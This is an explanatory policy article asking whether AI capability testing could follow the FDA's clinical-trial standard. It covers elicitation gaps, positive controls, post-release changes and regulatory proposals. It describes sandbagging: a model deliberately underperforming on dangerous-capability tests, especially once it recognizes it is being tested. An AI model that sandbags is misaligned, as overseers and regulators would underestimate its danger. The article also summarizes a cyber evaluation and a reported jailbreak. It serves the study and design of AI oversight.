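# Can AI testing have a clinical-trial standard? Elicitation gaps, sandbagging and changes after release

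## What drug law asks of a trial and how AI models are tested

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must show that the drug is safe and that it works. Since 1962, the law has required the proof that it works to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In practice this means clinical trials, in which researchers typically give the drug to some patients and something else to comparable patients, then compare the results.

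AI models, the systems behind chatbots and automated coding tools, have no close equivalent to the clinical-trial standard for drugs. Developers and a few government institutes do run capability evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If lawmakers want to require these evaluations, they have to decide what makes one good enough, and drug law is the obvious precedent. Some writers think a drug-style standard would work for AI, while others think an AI model is too unlike a drug. A third view is that regulators should judge the developer's whole argument for safety, with test results as one part of it.

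### How the law came to require proof that a drug works

Before 1962, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically unless the government objected, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). Congress changed both rules with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. An application now needed FDA approval to take effect, and the FDA had to refuse any drug for which there was "a lack of substantial evidence" that it would do what its label claimed.

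Congress wrote its own definition of "substantial evidence", which remains almost unchanged in section 355(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. The evidence must consist of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones. Experts with the training and experience to judge the drug's effectiveness must carry them out, and such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the results that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on its label. A doctor's belief that a drug works is not enough. The Supreme Court noted that the hearings behind the 1962 act showed a marked concern that physicians' impressions, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

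The FDA asked expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences to review the roughly 4,000 drugs still on the market from the years when the law required proof only of safety. The panels found that 70 percent of the makers' claims for these drugs, which numbered about 16,500, lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use claimed.

The amount of evidence that counts as "substantial" has changed, though the statute's main sentence has not. The FDA generally read that sentence as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress added that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could suffice. In June 2026 the FDA issued a nonbinding revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), to explain how companies across disease areas can use that option. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA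 Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as making this exception the default. The firm also points to a looser approach to statistics. Drug trials commonly use a one-sided p-value threshold of 0.025. This means that if the drug did nothing, a result this good would occur by chance at most 2.5 percent of the time. Under the draft, the FDA might accept a weaker result if earlier knowledge suggests the drug is likely to work, and might want a stronger one if success seemed improbable before the trial.

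### What makes a trial adequate and well-controlled

The FDA defined "adequate and well-controlled" in a regulation it issued in 1970, eight years after Congress passed the statute, which left the phrase undefined. The current text is section 314.126 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), which the FDA last amended in 2002.

Under this regulation, a trial is meant to separate the drug's effect from everything else that might explain a patient's recovery. Patients often get better without treatment, some feel better just because they took a pill, and some only look better to a hopeful doctor. Most of the features in the regulation deal with one of these problems.

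An adequate study has a clear statement of its objectives and methods of analysis. If the researchers did not describe the methods in the study plan (the protocol), they should explain afterwards how they chose them. The study also needs a valid comparison with a control. The regulation recognizes five kinds: a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, no treatment, a treatment already known to work, and the historical record of similar patients. The FDA usually reserves historical controls for special cases, such as a cancer with high and predictable mortality or a general anaesthetic, whose effect is obvious.

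When a trial finds that a new drug and a known treatment give the same results, both may have worked or neither may have. The researchers should therefore assess the trial's ability to detect a difference, which trial designers call assay sensitivity.

The remaining features concern bias and measurement. The researchers must have good grounds for believing that the subjects have the disease. They must assign subjects to groups, ordinarily at random, so that the groups are comparable. They must also limit bias among subjects, observers and analysts, for example by blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. Their methods of measuring patients' responses must be "well-defined and reliable", and their analysis must be good enough to assess the drug's effects. Studies without proper controls can support a claim of effectiveness but cannot be the only basis for it, and the FDA does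 not consider isolated case reports.

For a study to count as adequate, the regulation also requires the test drug to be "standardized as to identity, strength, quality, purity, and dosage form". Strength is the amount of active ingredient in each unit, and dosage form is whether the drug comes as a tablet, an injection or something else. The stated reason is "to give significance to the results". If the pills in the trial varied, or differed from the pills in the pharmacy, nobody would know which product the results described. Under the U.S. Code, the application must include a full statement of the drug's composition and a full description of how the company makes it, and the FDA must refuse approval if the manufacturing methods cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The FDA judges effectiveness under the conditions of use written on the label, which include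 the dose a patient should take.

The director of the FDA's drug center may waive any of these design criteria, wholly or in part, for a particular study. A company that petitions for a waiver must name the criteria, explain why they do not reasonably apply, describe what it did or will do instead, and argue that the results still amount to substantial evidence. The waiver provision covers design features such as randomization and blinding, but not the requirement that the drug be standardized, which is in a separate paragraph of the regulation. That requirement for a fixed product is the hardest to meet for AI models.

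### What the Supreme Court approved in 1973

*Hynson* concerned Lutrexin, a drug its maker recommended for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. To prove that it worked, the company first sent a list of literature references, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later added more data, which the FDA also found inadequate. The agency withdrew approval of the drug without a hearing, saying the company had offered no evidence that met the new regulation.

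The Supreme Court upheld the FDA's power to deny a hearing when a company's submission plainly contains no adequate and well-controlled study. Nobody in the case disputed that the regulation expressed established scientific principles, and the Court found its strictness "amply justified" by the history of the 1962 act. Hynson still got its hearing because a majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to earn one. Justice Powell agreed with that result, but he thought the FDA's threshold might go beyond the statute and deprive companies of the hearing Congress had promised them.

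In a footnote that matters for anyone writing a similar rule for AI, the Court distinguished precise requirements from vague ones. The requirement that a report summarize its statistical methods is precise, since anyone can check whether the summary is there. But whether researchers had "adequate assurance" that their subjects were "suitable" is a matter of judgment, and the FDA might not be entitled to turn a company away on that ground without a hearing. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, a federal appeals court later declined to sort regulations permanently into the two classes, because a rule's precision varies with the context. A legal standard for tests can therefore contain words like "adequate", though it is harder to enforce where its wording is vague.

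### Safety has a different test

Section 355(d) of the U.S. Code treats safety separately from effectiveness. The FDA must refuse a drug if the company's reports "do not include adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe under the conditions of use on the proposed label. It must also refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The safety wording does not require a control group or blinding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the list of design features likewise applies to claims of effectiveness, and a careful uncontrolled study may provide valuable safety data.

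This standard can also rise over time. The withdrawal provisions require the FDA to withdraw approval if new kinds of test, or tests that did not seem reasonably applicable when the drug was approved, mean that it is no longer shown to be safe.

A test for dangerous abilities in an AI model is much closer to drug law's safety requirement than to its effectiveness requirement, because it measures potential for harm and gives no evidence that the model is useful. *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the AI Now Institute's account of a discussion among experts on drugs, law and computing, notes that regulators must evaluate a drug's safety and efficacy together. AI policy has concentrated on safety, and there is no agreement on what efficacy would mean for AI. So people who propose a "clinical-trial standard" for AI testing are usually applying the design rules of the effectiveness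 standard to a safety test.

The difference affects who gains from a bad test. A drug company needs its effectiveness trial to show that the drug works, so a trial too small or careless to detect an effect hurts the company. A developer that wants to release a model would prefer that a test for dangerous abilities find none, and a weak test makes that more likely.

A model can also fail repeatedly by chance at a task it can do. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time will still fail ten straight attempts about one time in twenty. Ten failures therefore leave considerable doubt about whether the model can do the task, whereas one success proves that it can. The calculation also assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance on every attempt.

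### One capability evaluation, step by step

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The test is a good example to follow because the institute published most of the details.

**Threat.** An evaluation starts from a harm that someone worries about. In this case, the worry was that an attacker who already had access to part of a company's network could direct a model to take over the rest with little human help.

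The testers then need a task that stands in for the harm. The institute built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the same simulation, describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to scout the network, steal credentials, and move from machine to machine.

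**Model version.** Training sets an AI model's weights, the numbers it computes with. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, as they keep training, so testers have to know which one they have. After its first report, the institute received a newer checkpoint of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 before. Those numbers alone could be luck, since by Fisher's exact test two equally able versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. But the newer checkpoint also solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

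The prompt is the instruction the model receives. The institute did not include it in its report, but said that the testers explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access.

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. In the original evaluation on The Last Ones, the testers used a standard design in which the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and repeats the cycle. The model had the hacking tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some other specialist tools. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) ran models in their own developers' coding software where it existed, and ran two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, in Anthropic's Claude Code because they had none of their own. Each score in that study reflects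 both the model and the scaffold, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

**Computing budget.** There is no agreed limit on how much effort a model may use in a test, or agreed unit for measuring it. The institute made ten attempts and allowed 100 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) for each. *AgentCyberRange* instead allowed 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for attacks across internal networks, with a two-hour limit on any task.

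Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

From this, the institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The institute said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended target, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It advised organisations to keep up with security updates and access controls. The report included no decision on whether Anthropic could release the model.

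In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter define drug regulation as a minimum of required experiments and a possible state veto based on the results. The institute ran the experiment, but its report did not come with a veto.

### What can separate the result from the truth

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It includes the testers' choices of prompt, scaffold, tools and budget, and can include fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights. If the testers do this badly, the model will look less capable than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. The AI Security Institute found that the model it tested was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to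 do better with more, so even this generous test probably understated the danger. Whereas a drug's label fixes the recommended dose, an attacker chooses the budget for an attack and may choose a larger one than the testers did.

A model, unlike a drug, may also underperform deliberately, either by its own choice or because someone trained or told it to. Researchers call this sandbagging. It is more plausible if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is probably being tested. Blinding in a drug trial keeps patients from knowing which treatment they got, because that knowledge could distort the result, but they still know they are in a trial. Testers who worry about sandbagging have to hide the test itself from the model.

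The system can also change after the test. Developers and users may fine-tune a model, put it in a better scaffold, give it new tools or remove its safeguards. Any of these post-release modifications may make an accurate result out of date.

### How close current practice comes

AI's closest equivalent to the FDA's list of trial features may be *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary checklist for developers who report on tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) compare it to the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Several items resemble those in section 314.126. Under the checklist, a report should explain which threat the test concerns and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also describe the scoring, the number of runs and the uncertainty, give a human baseline or some other comparison, and state whether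 the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusions wrong.

Other items apply only to AI. The report should name the exact model version, describe the elicitation, and list the safeguards that were switched on. A developer who tests only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around them. The report should also describe any changes to the test. OpenAI, for example, turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but a harder test also produces lower scores, which make the model look safer.

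McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could meet every item with a thorough report of a poor evaluation. The drug regulation also calls for a detailed report, but so that the FDA can judge whether the study was any good.

One kind of AI test, the human uplift study, resembles a clinical trial. Researchers give some people access to a model and leave others with ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning them at random, and compare how well the two groups do at a task. Anthropic described a controlled trial of this kind, on help with acquiring and planning the use of bioweapons, in its report on Claude 4. The test on The Last Ones had no such control group, only other models and an estimate of human working time for comparison. This matters little when the question is whether a model can carry out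 an attack alone. A simulated network is not taken over without an attacker, so the result needs no correction like the one a drug trial makes for patients who recover on their own.

The FDA judges a drug for the uses on its label, which is harder to match in AI testing because a general-purpose model has no such list. The AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications of AI, and that identifying all the possible harms of the underlying model in advance may be intractable. Testers therefore choose a few threats and test for those.

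The table lists the main elements of a drug trial beside their nearest AI counterparts. The last column marks the three elements where even a careful test can misrepresent the system people end up using.

| Drug trial | Nearest AI counterpart | Can a careful test still mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Compound, standardized in identity, quality and purity | Exact model version, with its weights and active safeguards | **Yes**, through post-release modification |
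| Dose, including strength and dosage form | Elicitation: prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts | **Yes**, through an elicitation gap |
| Control group | Other models, human baselines, or people working without the model | Not marked |
| Blinding of patients and researchers | Keeping the model from recognizing the test | **Yes**, through sandbagging |
| Labelled use | The threats that testers choose to study | Not marked |

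## The case for a drug-style testing standard

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration might issue an executive order on new AI models. He said models that could create security vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* and Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) both reported the remark. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software.

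Michael Posner, who directs New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and several others had proposed something similar before Hassett did, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a Just Security article by one of Posner's colleagues. The order President Trump signed in June ruled out mandatory licensing. Hassett had not said what would count as proof of safety, and the more detailed versions of the proposal come from outside the government.

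### Two detailed proposals

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that every frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) should have to pass an independent evaluation before release. Sexton says the United States already vets medicines, nuclear technology and cars before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, but the other two fit.

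Sexton's best argument is that officials can already block AI releases without any agreed test. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and reported it to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had changed. Under a statutory process, developers would at least know in advance what evidence matters.

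Under this proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, could do the vetting. Private auditors licensed by the government, called independent verification organizations, could do it instead. Evaluation would continue after release, trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton acknowledges that both options have drawbacks. An agency like the FDA can take years to act, while developers release models every few months. Private auditors would depend on fees from the companies they audit, and could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

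Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the process itself in more detail. Salvador wants "approval regulation", the same term that Benamouzig and Carpenter use for drug law, but takes most of the design from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme runs as follows:

1. A developer plans to train a model with more computation than a threshold set in law. The plan brings the model into the certification process before it exists.
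2. The developer applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how its capabilities will progress, and verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training cannot start until the regulator agrees.
3. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a "certification basis" and a plan. The regulator lists each requirement for legal deployment, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one.
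4. After training, the experiments go ahead. As in aviation, the developer has to show compliance and the regulator has to find that the showing is good enough.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure after release.

The deployment card would serve some of the same purposes as a drug label. A general-purpose model has no natural list of uses, but a regulator could still specify the conditions under which its release is legal, such as having certain safeguards switched on. The forecasts can also show the regulator, before the final tests, that a model is hard to predict, if it is far more capable halfway through training than its developer predicted.

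Salvador also lists what could go wrong. A developer might use an uncertified model inside the company, where the regulator would have trouble noticing. A threshold based on computation may cover safe models. Most seriously, the regulator needs a complete list of requirements and, for each one, an experiment that reliably shows whether a model meets it.

### Rules for testing instead of a fixed test

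A law that named a particular AI benchmark could be useless within a year or two, once every new model had solved it. Drug law avoids this problem because it describes the features of a good trial and leaves the design to the researchers. An antibiotic trial may count cured infections over two weeks, while a cholesterol drug trial may follow thousands of people for years and count heart attacks. Both can be adequate and well-controlled. The FDA wrote its first list of features in 1970, before statins or HIV drugs existed, and companies later tested both kinds of drug under it.

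An AI rule of this kind would require the developer to say which threat a test represents, decide in advance what result would clear the model, identify the exact model version, report how hard the testers tried, and show that the test could have caught the ability if the model had it. The rule would not name a specific test, such as The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview. Once models can solve that simulation easily, testers could build a harder one under the same rule.

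In Salvador's scheme, the regulator and the developer decide for each model whether a test is good enough, before the results come in. Drug companies can do something similar by asking the FDA to agree to a trial's design in advance. Reviewing designs case by case takes many expert staff, and CAISI has few. In May 2026, Federal News Network reported that CAISI had done 40 evaluations and cited a think tank's count of about 30 employees. A flexible standard would strain an agency of that size more than a fixed test would, because every developer could propose its own design and argue for it.

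Just Security suggests starting with cybersecurity. Experts dispute how to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but testers can clearly tell when a model has exploited a software vulnerability. This is a good reason to start there, although a failure is less conclusive than a success, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts.

### Whether the science has to come first

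The history of medicine suggests that lawmakers need not wait for a finished science of AI evaluation before setting a legal standard, though many people think the science is too young for one. Benamouzig and Carpenter write that modern drug treatment "co-evolved with systematic testing regimes". A company cannot earn money from a new molecule until a regulator authorizes it, and they argue that this requirement underpins a vast worldwide system of experiments. They also consider the rise of the biotech industry inseparable from the rules that govern its products.

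One of the disasters that led to those rules shows how little testing some companies did without them. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep infections. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the company's laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance before 633 crates were sent out. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors reported deaths, and more than 100 people died. Scientists already knew how to test a liquid for poison, but no law required the company to do it until Congress passed one in 1938.

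In 1962 Congress required adequate drug trials and left the FDA to define what counted as adequate. Supporters of an AI standard can therefore argue that Congress should require adequate evaluations now and let a regulator work out the details.

The parallel is weaker than it looks because drug trials were an established method before the law required them. British researchers published a randomized trial of streptomycin, a treatment for tuberculosis, in 1948, at least 14 years after which Congress demanded such evidence. The law gave companies a reason to use and refine a method that scientists already trusted. AI testers have no similarly trusted method for showing that a model lacks an ability. Benamouzig and Carpenter themselves credit scientific innovation as well as public demand and political pressure after crises. Salvador says that approval regulation can be effective only if agencies,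 companies and researchers first improve their evaluation techniques. The history is a good argument for requiring tests and paying for better ones, but a weaker one for letting today's tests alone decide whether a model may be released.

### How a failed attempt can count as evidence

Most drug trials are designed to show that an effect exists, but a capability evaluation that clears a model has to show that an ability is absent, which seems much harder. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, whenever a trial finds no difference between two drugs.

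If patients improve equally on a new antidepressant and an established one, they might have improved without either. Under the active-control provision of section 314.126, a company that compares its drug with a known treatment should therefore address assay sensitivity, the study's ability to detect a difference between treatments. The company should also explain why it believes the drugs worked in this study, for example by citing earlier trials in which the established drug beat a placebo.

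ICH E10 is a guideline on control groups that regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on in 2000. It defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A company testing a new drug against an established one can support assay sensitivity with past results if similar trials have regularly shown that the established drug beats a placebo, and the new trial used similar patients, doses and measurements. Or it can add a placebo group to the new trial. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effect. The guideline gives depression as a condition where past results are unreliable evidence of assay sensitivity, because good trials of effective antidepressants often fail to show a benefit.

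ICH E10 also warns that a drug company hoping to find no difference has less reason to run a careful trial. If patients skip their pills or doctors measure symptoms inconsistently, the trial can miss a real difference. A developer that hopes its model will fail a test for dangerous abilities likewise has less reason to test carefully.

The closest AI equivalent of the established drug would be a positive control, which in laboratory work is a sample that definitely contains what the test is looking for. Here it would be a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Testers would give it the same tasks as the new model, with the same tools and budget. An older model that has already succeeded at similar tasks could serve, and so could a test model that researchers have built with a known hidden capability. The possible results would mean different things:

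| Positive control | New model | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The test can detect the ability, so the failure is some evidence that the new model lacks it |
| Fails | Fails | Very little; the tasks may be broken or the elicitation too weak |
| Succeeds or fails | Succeeds | The new model has the ability |

For example, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps in the simulation The Last Ones. If another laboratory reported that a new model had stalled at step 5 of the same simulation, it could run Mythos Preview on its own setup. If Mythos Preview also stalled at step 5, the setup would be a more likely cause than the new model's limitations.

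No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so drug regulators also have the company name a margin in advance. The margin is the largest loss of effect the company would accept, and the trial has to rule out anything worse. An AI rule could set a margin for a model's success rate. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At that confidence level, showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 attempts, all failures, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. At the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, 299 attempts could use about 30 billion tokens.

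A positive control can also show how far to correct such a figure. Suppose a model succeeds 60 percent of the time with the best known elicitation methods but only 30 percent of the time in the new test. The test is bringing out half of what that model can do. If it also brought out half of what the new model can do, a ceiling of 1 percent would really be about 2 percent.

A positive control run on an older model is good at exposing a broken test, and a law could reasonably require one. Its main weakness is that it cannot prove the same test brings out the full abilities of a new model. The new model may need different prompts or tools, or it may underperform on purpose when the older one did not.

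### Medicines and devices that change after approval

Drug law requires a standardized product, but drug companies still change their products, and the FDA has rules for deciding when a change calls for new evidence. A testing standard for AI could use similar rules to handle developers' frequent changes.

When a company changes an approved drug, its duties under federal regulation (21 CFR 314.70) depend on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. If that potential is substantial, as with most changes to the formula, the company must file a supplement to its application and wait for approval before distributing the new version. For a moderate change, it must file a supplement but can usually start distributing after 30 days, and in some cases at once. It reports minor changes, such as removing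 an ingredient that affects only the drug's color, in an annual report.

An AI law could sort changes in a similar way. Further training on hacking tasks might need approval, a new web-browsing tool might need advance notice, and a redesigned menu might need only a line in a yearly report. This would spare the developer a full evaluation after every update. It would work only if people could tell in advance which changes matter, as chemists often can with changes to a drug.

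Biologics, medicines such as antibodies and vaccines, are a closer match. Companies make many of them in living cells, and a small change in the process can alter the product in ways that are hard to detect. Under the ICH Q5E guideline of 2004, the company therefore does a comparability study, measuring the product before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough about the product to predict that the remaining differences will not harm patients. If it can't predict this, it may have to do animal studies or new clinical trials. An AI developer could likewise rerun a small set of tests after each update and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores moved by more than an agreed amount.

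Comparability studies depend on measuring the right things. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anemia drug sold outside the United States, replaced one stabilizing ingredient with another. Over the next few years, a growing number of patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about the exact cause. AI developers know much less about which quick tests predict a dangerous ability than drug companies know about proteins, so surprises like this are probably more likely with AI.

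For software that changes often, the FDA has a third approach, the predetermined change control plan. When the maker of a medical device applies for authorization, it can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorized them and the FDA published guidance. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), compares the plans to writing software tests before the code, except that here "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

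A plan like this could cover many of an AI developer's scheduled updates, but not changes made by outsiders, such as a user who downloads a model's weights and retrains it, because outsiders have made no commitments to the regulator.

### The FDA's own ideas for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. The agency that enforces the drug standard is now working out how to test products built on the same kind of model that capability evaluations examine. But the paper does not set policy. On the web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches the paper discusses.

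Makers of medical software have usually evaluated it by testing a large, representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks generative AI's range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for this to be practical. The agency is considering a "competency-based" approach instead, inspired by how doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a medical student on every patient they might meet, so they test knowledge and judgment, and supervisors then watch the new doctor at work.

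Benchmarking would be the equivalent of the exam for a device. Innolitics lists ten elements in the FDA's scheme. Among other things, testers would check whether the device recognizes an emergency, calculates doses correctly for a patient's weight, and gives the same answers when someone rephrases the question. They would also try to talk it into giving advice outside its intended use, and would count refusing too much as a failure. The maker would set its methods and passing scores beforehand, and the graders would be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model.

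Clinical confirmation would follow. In its lightest form, the maker runs the device on past patients' data. The maker can also use "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output. Trained actors can play patients, and clinicians can judge the device's answers in real cases. For some devices, the maker would run a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial. How much of this a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, so even the FDA does not think every generative AI product needs a clinical trial.

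The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks from time to time, or have clinicians review a sample of real outputs. Innolitics strongly favors this trade because, it argues, a study before release captures one version of a product in one population. The firm helps companies get such devices authorized, so lighter review would benefit its clients. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, would concentrate the extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Monitoring is well suited to catching errors that show up gradually in ordinary use, but it helps much less against a single catastrophic misuse, the risk that most tests for dangerous abilities address.

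Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may update at any time. The FDA suggests a voluntary "foundation model device master file", in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file, with permission, in their applications. A lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive compared this to the files the FDA keeps on gel capsules, whose manufacturers do not want to share their recipes with every drug company that uses the capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorize the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges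 that model developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

The paper gives the drug analogy only limited support, because the FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, not the foundation model alone. That is sensible for a device with a stated medical purpose, but regulators under a frontier AI law would have to evaluate the model itself, often before anyone knows what others will build with it. The legal standard also differs, because device law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness rather than the "substantial evidence" that drug law requires.

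Critics have found problems even within medicine. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. More seriously, Lenz says the FDA has not explained how a maker should work out passing scores for a device whose answers vary and which may keep changing. That question arguably needs an answer before test methods are discussed, and it would also arise under an AI law. Lenz also doubts the proposed trade between evidence before and after release. The FDA has offered this trade for other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to go through with it.

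The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, with a clear account of where the device is and isn't reliable. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the FDA's risk scale, since two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

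Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, accountable for these devices. Some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency received more than 500 comments in all.

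The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices so far. It has authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none was a generative AI device. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a product that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and that uses a language model to talk with patients, but the firm says a fixed protocol underlies the conversation.

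## The case that the drug analogy fails

Some critics think AI models are too unlike drugs for a drug-style standard to work. Others object mainly to giving the government power to block a release. These objections are separate, since a law could require a developer to run adequate tests without letting any official block the release, but critics often raise both.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most careful account of where the drug analogy fails. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA and has also written about drug regulation with Benamouzig.

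### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system with two parts. The regulator requires a firm to do tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Many rules have only one of these parts. For example, an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked required developers of the largest models to report certain test results, but did not make release depend on them.

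The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Because the FDA can refuse a drug, companies follow its trial rules closely and run more trials than they otherwise would. They also want to stay on good terms with the agency, because their newest drugs are usually the most profitable and they will need approval for the next one. A law that kept the tests but dropped the veto would lose much of this pressure.

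### Firms, development and testing that regulators can see

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, the tests measure known risks, and drug development and testing are hard to hide. Doctors, insurers and a manageable number of companies help maintain these conditions. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

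A few well-known companies train frontier models, but many other firms build products on them, and cheap fine-tuning lets small groups change them significantly. Both often lack the expertise and inside information to test the results. Overseeing a complex industry can also require a large staff. As of May 2022, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, far more people than work at CAISI.

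Companies can rarely hide a new drug, partly because insurers pay only for listed products from recognized providers. A frontier training run is also hard to hide, since it needs a large data center whose owner may notice, but fine-tuning is easier to hide because it needs much less computing power. Someone could also steal an unreleased model, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late. Drug regulators seldom face this danger, because a drug that fails its trials goes unused.

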